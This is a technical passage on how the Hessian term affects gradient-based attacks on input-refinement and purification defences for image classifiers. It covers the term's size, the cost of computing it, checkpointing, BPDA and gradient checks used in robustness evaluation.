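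The cross-entropy for label $y$ is $-s_y + \log\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again removes the constant $e_y$ and leaves $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The chain rule then gives the input Hessian, with the same two parts as before:

$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J \;+\; \sum_c \big(p_c - (e_y)_c\big)\,\nabla^2 s_c.$$

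The sum on the right contains the curvature of the logits, which is zero wherever the logits are locally linear. They are locally linear at almost every image, because the exceptions lie exactly on a switching point and together have zero volume. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* proves the result for convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, with or without batch normalisation.

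The remaining matrix has a simple interpretation. Moving the image along a unit vector $v$ changes the logits at rates $r = Jv$, and the curvature in that direction is

$$v^\top H v = \sum_c p_c\,(r_c - \bar r)^2, \qquad \bar r = \sum_c p_c r_c.$$

This is the variance of the rates, with each class weighted by its probability. It is never negative, and it is zero when every class changes at the same rate.

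The same paper proves that the rank of $H$ is at most the number of classes. The true limit is one lower, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image therefore has at most nine independent directions with curvature, out of 3,072.

An attacker cannot safely drop the Hessian term just because $H$ has low rank. If the refined image lies in the same linear region as the incoming one, the attack gradient is $J^\top(p' - e_y)$, where $p'$ holds the probabilities at the refined image. The entries of $p' - e_y$ sum to zero, so this gradient is a combination of differences between logit gradients. Those differences span the nine-dimensional space in which $H$ can act, so the whole attack gradient lies in that space. A random direction has on average about 0.3% of its squared length there.

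### Confident predictions and Hedge Defense

The label $y$ does not appear in the ReLU formula, so the cross-entropy has the same Hessian for every label. The Hessian of Hedge Defense's refinement loss is therefore $-C$ times the matrix above, which explains the curvatures of 6 and −12 in the two-class example.

As the classifier becomes certain, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ shrinks to zero. The table shows this for ten classes when a single other class has all the probability not assigned to the top class. Curvature is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the logits, and the gradient columns give the gradients' lengths.

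| Top probability | Curvature, predicted label only | Gradient, predicted label only | Curvature, summed loss | Gradient, summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.020 | 9.5 |

With the predicted label alone, the gradient and the curvature both shrink as the prediction becomes more confident. A plain step then barely moves a confident image, and if the designer raises $\eta$ to move it further, the Hessian-dependent term grows in proportion. With the summed loss, the gradient stays large while the curvature shrinks, so a step can move the image a long way with almost no Hessian-dependent term. But this only helps on confident images. The curvature is greatest on low-confidence images, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that attacks usually produce low-confidence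 predictions.

### Kinks and smooth activations

The formula describes the loss inside one linear region. When the image crosses a boundary where a ReLU switches, the gradient jumps, but the Hessian on either side does not include the jump. For example, a curve made of straight pieces joining points on the parabola $x^2/2$ at intervals of 0.01 has zero second derivative on every piece. Yet its slope rises by 0.01 at each joint, and so by 1 over a unit distance, as the parabola's does. If a refinement step subtracts such a gradient, the refined image jumps at each joint, but automatic differentiation gives a Hessian of zero.

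The loss surface can also bend downwards at a kink. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* points out that a ReLU network's loss need not be a convex function of the image, even though its Hessian is positive semidefinite almost everywhere.

Smooth activations spread each ReLU kink over an interval, which gives the logits curvature again. The softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta u})$, approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative has a maximum of $\beta/4$ and integrates to 1 for every $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the curvature higher over a narrower range. Two networks with nearly identical outputs can therefore have very different Hessians at the same image.

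The logits' curvature can have either sign and need not have low rank. For the predicted label, the weights on this curvature are $p_c - (e_y)_c$, which approach zero as the prediction becomes certain. The weights in Hedge Defense's sum are $Cp_c - 1$. With ten classes, these approach 9 for the predicted class and −1 for each of the others, so in a smooth network confidence does not remove the curvature of Hedge Defense's refinement loss. The same applies to vision transformers, which usually combine smooth activations with attention layers.

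### SmoothHess: curvature at a chosen scale

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, define a useful Hessian for a ReLU network by smoothing its output. They average the network $f$ over Gaussian noise and take the Hessian of the average:

$$\nabla^2 h(x), \qquad h(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[f(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

Averaging the network's own Hessians over the noise would not work, because each of them is zero. Torop and colleagues instead extend Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian averages, to show that

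$$\nabla^2 h(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\Sigma^{-1}\delta\,\nabla f(x+\delta)^\top\big].$$

In practice, one samples noisy copies of the image, computes an ordinary gradient at each, multiplies it by the noise as shown and averages the results. If the gradient tends to increase in the direction of the noise, the estimated curvature in that direction is positive. For a single ReLU at its kink, noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives a curvature of about 4. The covariance $\Sigma$ sets the distance over which the curvature is measured. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, noise with standard deviation $r/\sqrt{n}$ per entry places almost all the copies at a distance of about $r$ from the image.

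Torop and colleagues tested whether this curvature helps predict a network's output. Using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they predicted the top class's logit at random points around each test image. At a radius of 0.25, a linear prediction from the smoothed gradient had a mean squared error of 0.013, and adding SmoothHess reduced it to 0.00098. At a radius of 1, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The logit's ordinary Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so all the improvement comes from kinks. For comparison, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

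Smoothing also matters for defences that add Gaussian noise before a plain refinement step. The average refined image is then $x - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\delta[\nabla g(x+\delta)]$, and its Jacobian is the identity minus $\eta$ times the SmoothHess of $g$. EOT misses the contribution of the kinks for the same reason it misses the jumps of a sign step.

### Step size and direction

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is often a poor measure of the term's effect, because the effect also depends on the direction of the attack gradient $a = \nabla\ell(z)$. If the curvature along $a$ is $\kappa = a^\top H a/\|a\|^2$, refinement multiplies the gradient's component along $a$ by $1 - \eta\kappa$, as in the two-class example. Even an eigenvalue of 1,000 has no effect on the attack if its eigenvector is perpendicular to $a$. When $a$ has components along several eigenvectors, the term also changes the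 gradient's direction.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how closely the loss gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, before and after adversarial fine-tuning (a few extra epochs of training on adversarial examples). Averaged over 1,000 test images, the absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Squaring these values gives the share of the top eigenvalue that acts along the gradient, roughly 18% before fine-tuning and 81% after. Fine-tuning would therefore have to shrink the top eigenvalue more than fourfold to reduce its contribution along the gradient.

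Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, found a looser match in an undefended network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They replaced its ReLUs with Swish, a smooth activation, and studied the Hessian of the difference between the two largest logits. For each image, they compared the length of the Hessian times the gradient with the most the Hessian stretches any unit vector. The gap was most often around 5 and was much larger for some images. Mustafa and colleagues concluded that the gradient direction gives a poor estimate of the worst-case curvature. For an attacker facing refinement, this means the worst-case curvature can greatly overstate the effect on the attack gradient.

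Both studies computed the gradient and the Hessian at the same image. In a refinement defence, the attack gradient comes from the refined image, so their alignment could differ.

### Measurements before and after adversarial training

The available measurements date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly concern small convolutional networks and ResNets, so they are a historical baseline for current vision models. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* directly reports the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian for two CIFAR-10 architectures, trained at several batch sizes without adversarial examples. All the networks had 100% training accuracy and about 77–80% test accuracy.

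| Network | Top eigenvalue, training images | Top eigenvalue, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 1.4 to 5.2 | 100 to 240 |
| Four convolutional layers | 0.15 to 12 | 230 to 704 |

The ReLU formula likely explains the gap, because these networks are nearly certain on the training images and less certain on the test images. At an eigenvalue of 200, a plain step with $\eta = 0.005$ is enough to cancel a gradient that lies along the top eigenvector. However, the eigenvalue did not predict robustness. In the smaller architecture, the top test eigenvalue was 100 after training with batches of 512 and 234 after training with batches of 32. Under a single-step attack of size 0.02, the first network kept 13% accuracy and the second kept 31%.

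Adversarial training lowers the curvature considerably. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian for their ResNet-18, averaged over 100 test images, before and after adversarial fine-tuning. Only a few were large, and fine-tuning greatly reduced those. They estimated the Hessian from gradients at two images a finite distance apart, so that it would include the effect of kinks. The flatter loss also narrows the gap between simple and stronger attacks. Within a budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

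Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature to test whether it contributes to robustness. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), penalises the change in the gradient when the image moves a short distance in a direction of high curvature. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for normal training. Mustafa and colleagues penalised both the gradients and the worst-case curvature of the logit differences. In preliminary tests on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, this outperformed penalising the gradients alone.

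Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured curvature without a Hessian. Their local linearity measure is the largest error of a linear prediction within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

$\gamma$ includes the effect of every kink the perturbation crosses. For a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a larger residual network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, $\gamma$ was around 10 when adversarial training used one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more. Adversarial training against a weak attack can therefore leave the loss surface highly curved.

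Qin and colleagues also turned the measure into a training penalty. A perturbation $\delta$ within the budget can change the loss by at most $|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma$, so they penalised both terms. The accuracy of a Wide-ResNet-28-8 trained this way fell from 54.2% under their weak attack to 51.1% under their strongest, while that of a comparable adversarially trained network fell from 56.8% to 48.8%.

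### Is the term "extremely small" in Hedge Defense?

Wu and colleagues cite "empirical evaluations" for their claim that the second derivatives they drop are "extremely small". Where they make this claim, they give no figure, name no network and don't say what the derivatives are small compared with. Their derivation also leaves out the step size, so there is no natural scale for judging the magnitude.

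Even correct measurements of the Hessian's individual entries could be misleading. Suppose the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 6, along a direction spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values. Each entry is about 0.002 in size, but the matrix still multiplies a gradient along that direction by 6.

The defence uses sign steps, whose derivative contains no Hessian, but the measurements above allow a rough estimate of the Hessian term for a version with plain steps and the same step size of 4/255. With ten classes, the test eigenvalues of 100 to 240 in the undefended two-layer networks become 1,000 to 2,400 for the summed loss. Multiplying these by the step size gives 16 to 38 for each step. The identity approximation assumes this number is close to zero.

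For an adversarially trained network, $\gamma \approx 0.1$ gives an indirect estimate of the Hessian's size. If the loss is quadratic and curves along a single direction spread evenly over the colour values, the eigenvalue is about 0.07. This is the smallest eigenvalue consistent with that $\gamma$. With it, the summed loss changes a gradient along that direction by about 1% per step, or 23% over 20 steps if the curvature stays constant. If the direction involves only a tenth of the colour values, the eigenvalue is ten times larger, and 20 steps multiply the gradient by about 7.

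The claim is therefore most plausible for ReLU networks trained against multi-step attacks, on images they classify confidently. Some of Wu and colleagues' experiments fall outside those conditions. The strongest CIFAR-10 model in their main results uses SiLU (also called Swish), so the curvature of its logits also contributes to the Hessian. Their ImageNet networks came from a faster form of adversarial training. Such training can produce a flat loss, but Qin and colleagues' results with one and two PGD steps show why the flatness would need to be measured.

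## What does it cost to compute the Hessian term?

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 input values. The Hessian of its refinement loss has about 22.7 billion entries, which would take up about 91 GB as 32-bit numbers. An attacker never has to build this matrix, because the attack gradient $(I-\eta H(x))\nabla\ell(z)$ contains only the product of $H$ with one vector, which takes about as long to compute as a few ordinary gradients. The computing resources for an attack go mostly to running the refinement thousands of times and to the memory needed to differentiate through all its steps.

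### Hessian-vector products

Write $v$ for the vector that multiplies the Hessian. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla g(x + rv)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, turned this identity into an exact method that takes about as much computation as a gradient. He used it for second derivatives with respect to a network's weights, but it works the same way for inputs. The method applies $d/dr$ to each simple operation in the program that computes the gradient, using the sum, product and chain rules. The program then computes every intermediate value along with its rate of change along $v$, and ends with both $\nabla g$ and $Hv$.

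For the earlier example $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$, the gradient is $(2x_1x_2,\ x_1^2)$. The rules give $2v_1x_2 + 2x_1v_2$ for the first entry of $Hv$ and $2x_1v_1$ for the second. At $(1, 3)$ with $v = (1, 3)$, the product is $(12, 2)$. Subtracting a tenth of this from $v$ gives $(-0.2, 2.8)$. This is the same attack gradient as before, computed without writing down the matrix $H$.

Attack code usually computes the product by applying reverse mode twice. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, runs the network forwards, saves the intermediate values and then works back from the loss to the input. To find $Hv$, the program computes $\nabla g(x)$, takes its dot product with $v$, and backpropagates through that whole calculation while holding $v$ fixed. In the example, the dot product is $2x_1x_2 + 3x_1^2$, and its gradient at $(1, 3)$ is again $(12, 2)$. An attacker who unrolls a refinement doesn't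 need to program this separately, because backpropagating through $x - \eta\nabla g(x)$ already computes the product.

If one run of the network takes time $C$, a gradient with respect to the input takes about $2C$, with $C$ each for the forward and backward passes. A PyTorch forum thread, *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick*, gives estimates for the Hessian-vector product of about $4C$ using reverse mode twice and about $3C$ using a mixture of forward and reverse mode. The mixed method relies on the Hessian being symmetric. If a purifier's network outputs the score directly, its Jacobian may not be symmetric, and forward mode would multiply by the Jacobian instead of the transpose the attacker needs.

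In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed these methods on a residual network, a vision transformer and a language model, taking derivatives with respect to the weights. With compiled code in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the vision transformer and the language model. They suggest the difference may be because PyTorch's functional interface was new and they could not compile it.

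### Approximating the product with two gradients

An attacker can also estimate the product from gradients at two nearby images:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla g(x + rv) - \nabla g(x)}{r}.$$

The defence has already computed $\nabla g(x)$, so this takes only one more gradient, and the software doesn't have to compute second derivatives. But $r$ is difficult to choose. If it is too large, the gradient's curvature distorts the estimate by an amount roughly proportional to $r$. If it is too small, rounding error dominates. Pearlmutter identifies two sources of this error. Adding the tiny vector $rv$ to the much larger $x$ loses some of the digits of $rv$, and subtracting two nearly equal gradients leaves few correct digits in the difference.

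In the example, $r = 0.01$ gives $(12.06, 2.01)$ and $r = 0.001$ gives $(12.006, 2.001)$, compared with the exact $(12, 2)$. But at $r = 10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding alone can change the first entry by about 0.5. Dividing the difference between the gradients at $x + rv$ and $x - rv$ by $2r$ makes the error from curvature proportional to $r^2$, so $r$ can be larger, but this requires another gradient.

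For a ReLU network, the two methods can give different answers and both be correct. The exact product uses the Hessian inside one linear region, while a finite difference includes any kinks between the two images. A larger $r$ therefore measures curvature over a greater distance, much as a higher noise level does in SmoothHess.

### The time for a whole attack

As an example, we use a refinement with 20 plain gradient steps and a random start, attacked by PGD with 100 steps and 20 EOT draws per step. We count the work in gradient evaluations of the static model, each of which takes $2C$. The refinement takes 20 evaluations and the attack gradient at the refined image takes one more, so the identity approximation needs 21 per draw. The full gradient needs about one more evaluation ($2C$) for each refinement step, for a total of about 41 per draw.

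| Attack on one image | Gradient evaluations per draw | Total for 100 steps and 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Static model only, no draws needed | 1 | 100 |
| Identity approximation | 21 | 42,000 |
| Full gradient, all intermediate values kept | 41 | 82,000 |
| Full gradient, each refinement step run again | 61 | 122,000 |
| Full gradient, one-sided finite differences | 41 | 82,000 |

The Hessian term roughly doubles the time in this count. With the range Dagréou and colleagues measured for transformers in PyTorch, the full gradient would take four to five times as long as the identity approximation. Both attacks also include the refinement and the random draws, which together multiply the time by 420 relative to the attack on the static model.

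Random restarts multiply every total again, so five restarts with the full gradient would take 410,000 evaluations per image. An attacker can save time on a deterministic defence by dropping each image once it is misclassified. Kang, Song and Li (2023) continue with all the images in *DiffAttack*, their attack on diffusion purifiers, because a randomised defence may get an image wrong on one draw and right on the next.

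Published evaluations use budgets of this size. Lee and Kim (2023) used 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT draws on 512 images in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Each run took about two million gradients of the full defence, and they averaged five runs. For the 20-step refinement above, one such run would take about 84 million gradient evaluations of the static model.

Heavy computation can also make a result less precise, because evaluators test fewer images. Wesego and Rooshenas report that a five-step refinement of 128 CIFAR-10 images with the two-scale version of their purifier took 1.38 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Repeating it for 100 attack steps and 20 draws would take 46 minutes, not counting backward passes. They normally tested 512 images per trial, but used 128 for an attack that differentiates through the full refinement and 64 for another with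 100 attack steps. If the true robust accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 128 images has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, twice that from 512 images.

### Memory and recomputation

Memory is often the tighter limit. Reverse mode needs the activations, or intermediate values, of every layer it passes back through. With the identity approximation, the program can discard them after each refinement step. With the full gradient, it must keep them for all $K$ steps, and each step has activations from both the network and the calculation of its gradient. If the network's activations for one batch take 1 GB, 20 steps need roughly 40 GB. The number of attack steps doesn't affect this, nor does the number of EOT draws if the program runs them one after another and adds up their gradients. Smaller batches need less memory but use the hardware less efficiently.

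Kang and colleagues measured memory use for diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, with batches of 16 images on an RTX A6000 GPU. When they stored the activations of every step, memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the GPU ran out of memory before 30 steps. Lee and Kim say that this memory limit is why most papers on diffusion purification treated attacks that approximate the backward pass as the strongest available.

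Checkpointing avoids the problem by keeping only the image at the start of each refinement step. During the backward pass, the program works from the last step to the first. It reruns each step from its saved image, storing the activations, then multiplies the incoming vector by the step's Jacobian and discards the activations. In 32-bit numbers, a saved CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 KB and a 224 × 224 image about 0.6 MB. Kang and colleagues used this method, which they call segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, and the running time was comparable to that of the earlier method.

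Checkpointing computes the same gradient up to rounding if the second run of each step repeats the first exactly. The program has to save the random noise, or the seed that produced it, because new noise would give the Jacobian of a different step. Running each step again raises the count above from 41 to 61 gradient evaluations per draw. Finite differences can also use the saved images and gradients, with little memory and no repeated steps, but the products are approximate.

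Reversible computation avoids storing even the starting image of each step, by reconstructing it from the next image. To reverse a plain refinement step with output $z$, the program would solve $x = z + \eta\nabla g(x)$ for $x$ by repeated substitution, which converges if $\eta$ times the largest curvature is below 1 in size. This takes several gradient evaluations per step, and rounding errors grow wherever the refinement draws images together. Reversing ten steps that each shrink distances to 40% of their previous size magnifies an error by a factor of nearly 10,000. Since checkpointed images take so little space, reversibility would save more memory inside the network, where the activations are much larger. *Moonwalk* (Krylov, Karamzade and Fox, 2024) reduces memory in this setting by computing exact gradients in forward mode, but it needs an invertible network, and an attacker has to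 work with whatever architecture the defender chose.

The adjoint method computes gradients through refinements that follow a differential equation, and it avoids storing activations by solving a second equation backwards in time. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim tested the method on a classifier with a differential-equation layer that Croce and colleagues also examined. Under AutoAttack, the classifier's robust accuracy was 57.8% with adjoint gradients and 49.3% when they backpropagated directly through the solver's steps. A method that saves memory can therefore weaken the attack even though it appears to compute the full gradient.

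When direct backpropagation doesn't fit in memory, Lee and Kim recommend differentiating through a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This gives the gradient of a slightly different function, but they found it much more effective than the adjoint method. On DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the shorter version.

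### Truncated unrolling

Another way to save memory is to backpropagate through only the last $m$ refinement steps and use the identity for the others:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(z_K) \approx (I - \eta H_{K-m})\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla\ell(z_K).$$

Setting $m = 0$ gives the identity approximation, and $m = K$ gives the full gradient. In their main PGD tests, Wesego and Rooshenas use what they call a one-step gradient approximation through the refinement, and they differentiate through the whole refinement in a separate check.

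Truncation is common in bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another, as when a developer tunes a setting that affects every step of training. There, if each step shrinks the influence of earlier ones, the last few steps contribute most of the gradient. But in input refinement the attacker's change enters only at the start, so its effect passes through every step. Dropping the early steps leaves out their shrinkage and makes the gradient too large.

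In the ten-step version of the two-class example, the product of all ten factors was 0.058, but the product of the last five is 0.53, so the gradient truncated to those steps is about nine times too large. Keeping the first five steps instead would give 0.11 and use the same memory. All these gradients point in the same direction in this example, so sign-based PGD would take the same step with any of them. With more than one direction of curvature, truncation could also change the gradient's direction.

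### Implicit differentiation

If a refinement runs until it converges, the attacker can differentiate the condition that holds at the end and ignore the path. This works well when the refinement loss penalises distance from the incoming image, as in

$$G(z, x) = g(z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|z - x\|^2,$$

where the refinement minimises over $z$ and holds $x$ fixed. Wesego and Rooshenas include a squared-distance term of this kind in the simplest form of their general objective. At the minimum $z^*$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is zero, so $\nabla g(z^*) + \lambda(z^* - x) = 0$. If the attacker moves $x$ slightly, $z^*$ must move so that the condition still holds. Differentiating it gives

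$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = \Big(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}H(z^*)\Big)^{-1}.$$

With a curvature of 6 and $\lambda = 4$, for instance, the refined image moves 40% as far as the incoming one.

The attacker can compute the attack gradient $u$ without inverting this matrix, by solving $(I + H/\lambda)\,u = \nabla\ell(z^*)$ with the conjugate gradient method. This requires only Hessian-vector products, and Pearlmutter describes this use of his technique for computing them. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient takes at most as many iterations as there are input values, and it can take far fewer. If $g$ is the cross-entropy of a ReLU network with ten classes, $H$ has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so ten iterations are enough. The memory required doesn't depend on the number of refinement steps.

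The formula applies at the minimum, but a real defence stops after a fixed number of steps and may not have converged. It also assumes that $I + H/\lambda$ is invertible and that the loss is smooth at the minimum, and it needs changes if pixel limits hold some values constant. Without the distance penalty, a refinement that converges to a strict minimum of $g$ sends all nearby images to the same point, so the derivative is zero and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

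### How software loses the term

If the software treats the subtracted gradient as a constant, backpropagation still passes through the step's starting point and returns a non-zero gradient. The attack loss may also rise as expected, so the evaluator may see no error message or obvious failure.

In PyTorch, `create_graph=True` keeps an inner gradient differentiable, while `retain_graph=True` only keeps the existing record of the computation for another backward pass. The *CLIPure* researchers later acknowledged that their original evaluation set `retain_graph=True` but not `create_graph=True`. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that EOT doesn't help, because averaging gradients that all lack the Hessian term gives an average that lacks it too.

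A programmer can also cut the gradient's link to the image explicitly. Commands such as `detach` return a tensor, the software's array of numbers, without the record of how it was computed, and converting a tensor to an ordinary array has the same effect. There may be a good reason to do this in a defence's own update, as the purifier in *TARO* does with its target image, but an evaluator may then need to write a separate version of the update for the attack.

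When Wesego and Rooshenas removed the command that holds the target fixed, the robust accuracy of their three-scale version fell from 88.6% to 87.1%. They take this as evidence that the defence doesn't rely on broken gradients. However, removing the command also changes the refinement gradient, and therefore the defence itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate what an attacker loses by treating the target as constant.

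Custom operations cause similar problems. A hand-written backward pass may provide a correct first derivative but no way to differentiate it again. Some libraries then stop with an error, but code that computes the backward pass from detached values can silently return a wrong second derivative. The identity approximation may also be built into the defence's code. *CLIPure* gives the example of RDC, a diffusion-based classifier whose custom backward pass returns the incoming gradient unchanged. An evaluator who runs PGD on that code uses the identity approximation, perhaps without noticing.

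### Checking the gradient of the full defence

An evaluator can catch these mistakes by comparing the attack gradient with changes in the loss. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a small distance $r$, the slope of the loss along $v$ should satisfy

$$\frac{L(F(x+rv), y) - L(F(x-rv), y)}{2r} \approx v\cdot\nabla_x L(F(x), y).$$

The left side needs only two runs of the full defence, and the attacker's code doesn't have to differentiate it. *The Autodiff Cookbook*, from JAX, makes the same comparison for a small model's weights, and the two sides are 1.3018 and 1.3007. JAX's `check_grads` function can also test second derivatives. Applying it to the refinement loss alone would show that the software can compute the Hessian correctly, but the attack might still leave out the Hessian term.

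The earlier example shows how the check finds a missing term. Let the attack loss be $z_1 + 3z_2$, which has gradient $(1, 3)$ everywhere, and let $\eta = 0.1$. With $x_2$ fixed at 3, the loss after refinement is 9.09797 at $x_1 = 1.01$ and 9.10197 at $x_1 = 0.99$. The slope is therefore $-0.2$, which matches the full gradient but not the $+1$ given by the identity approximation.

A practical version of the check is as follows:

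1. Fix the random noise and any batch statistics, and use 64-bit numbers if possible.
2. Compute the gradient with the attack's own code, and compute the identity approximation separately.
3. Take $v$ along the difference between the two gradients. Among directions of length 1, this is where their predicted slopes differ most. If the gradients are equal, use several random directions and the direction of the attack gradient itself.
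4. Repeat the comparison for values of $r$ from about 0.1 down to $10^{-5}$, and look for a range over which the measured slope is stable.

The noise has to be identical in both runs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across draws, independent noise at $r = 0.001$ gives the measured slope a standard deviation of about 70, which would hide almost any error in the gradient.

A defence with sign steps may have no range of $r$ over which the measured slope is stable. At very small $r$ the slope should match the identity approximation, but at larger $r$ it changes as gradient entries switch sign and the refined image jumps. The code may then be correct, but the gradient it computes is a poor predictor of how the defence responds over the distances that PGD moves an image.

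## When can an attacker leave the Hessian term out?

An attacker only needs an image that fools the full defence, however the search found it. Many attacks therefore replace the exact gradient with a substitute that takes less compute, and several have broken published defences without computing second derivatives. Showing that a defence is robust is harder, because a substitute may fail where the exact gradient would succeed.

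### The identity approximation

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation) for defences whose preprocessing has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the preprocessing with a similar, differentiable function on the backward pass. The simplest version, the identity approximation, uses the identity function.

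A preprocessor that removes a small perturbation returns nearly the same image, $R(x) \approx x$, so Athalye and colleagues approximate its derivative by that of the identity. But two functions can have similar values and very different derivatives. At a minimum of the refinement loss, the gradient is zero, so a plain refinement step returns exactly the image it received, yet its Jacobian is still $I - \eta H$. With a curvature of 6 and $\eta = 1/6$, the step cancels any small change along the curved direction.

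Similar values do guarantee similar average slopes over longer distances. Suppose the input is a single number and the refinement never moves it by more than $r$. Between two inputs a distance $d$ apart, the average slope of the refinement differs from 1 by at most $2r/d$. If $r$ is a tenth of $d$, the average slope lies between 0.8 and 1.2, however the derivative behaves in between. Hedge Defense can move a colour value by up to 8/255, and two images within the attacker's budget differ by at most 16/255 in each value. Even at that distance, the bound only places the average slope between 0 and 2.

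The attacker has to keep the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against another defence. They also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations, because each step is slightly wrong.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to search near the incoming image for a more probable one. The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks that differentiate through the unrolled search, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity approximation to reduce the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a handwritten digit with a similar output from a generator.

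The identity approximation is still common in evaluations of purifiers. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses it because of the time and memory needed for exact gradients, and acknowledges that it ignores how purification affects the gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas include such an attack with 50 iterations and 15 random draws per step. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses it because projection, clipping and iterative optimisation make its purifier hard to differentiate, and relies on up to 200 attack steps to make up for the inexact gradient. Extra steps help if the errors vary from step to step, since they then partly cancel, but errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel.

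BPDA can also use a closer approximation of the defence than the identity. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the attacker trains a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to imitate a defence based on image compression, then backpropagates through the U-Net. This attack and white-box PGD were the strongest tested. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which evaluates diffusion purifiers on web pages shown to AI agents, uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. It uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step.

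### Averaged gradients, shorter refinements and transfer

An attacker who wants to avoid second derivatives can still use more of the refinement than its final image. One option is to average the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\ell(z_k).$$

This is the gradient of the average loss along the refinement path, with each part of the path treated as the identity. The attacker assumes that pushing all the intermediate images towards a wrong class will also push the final one there. Averaging can help when the gradient at the final image is very small. In the ten-step two-class example, the derivative of the attack loss with respect to the log-odds shrinks from 0.40 at the incoming image to 0.04 at the final one, so earlier images contribute more to the average.

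Another option is to run fewer refinement steps during the attack and test the resulting images on the full-length defence. This assumes that the shortened and full-length defences respond similarly to changes in the incoming image. The assumption is plausible for Hedge Defense because its projection keeps each colour value within a range 16/255 wide, which four steps of 4/255 can cross. Wu and colleagues also found that the refinement converges quickly. With the identity approximation, using five steps instead of 20 reduces the gradient evaluations per random draw from 21 to six.

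With plain gradient steps, a refinement that takes fewer steps may stop well short of where the full one ends. The attacker can compensate with larger steps, but this also changes the Jacobian. The shorter diffusion purifiers that Lee and Kim recommend avoid this problem because they remove the same total amount of noise as the full ones.

A transfer attack from the static model avoids differentiating through the refinement, but it succeeds only if the refinement doesn't undo the errors. That depends partly on how far the attack pushed each image past the decision boundary. Square, an attack that queries the classifier without using gradients, tends to stop as soon as it finds an error. In Wu and colleagues' tests on one network, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under Square from the static model's 66.91% to 79.24%. PGD continues to raise the loss after an error, and its images were harder to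 correct, with Hedge Defense raising accuracy from 63.17% to 66.38%.

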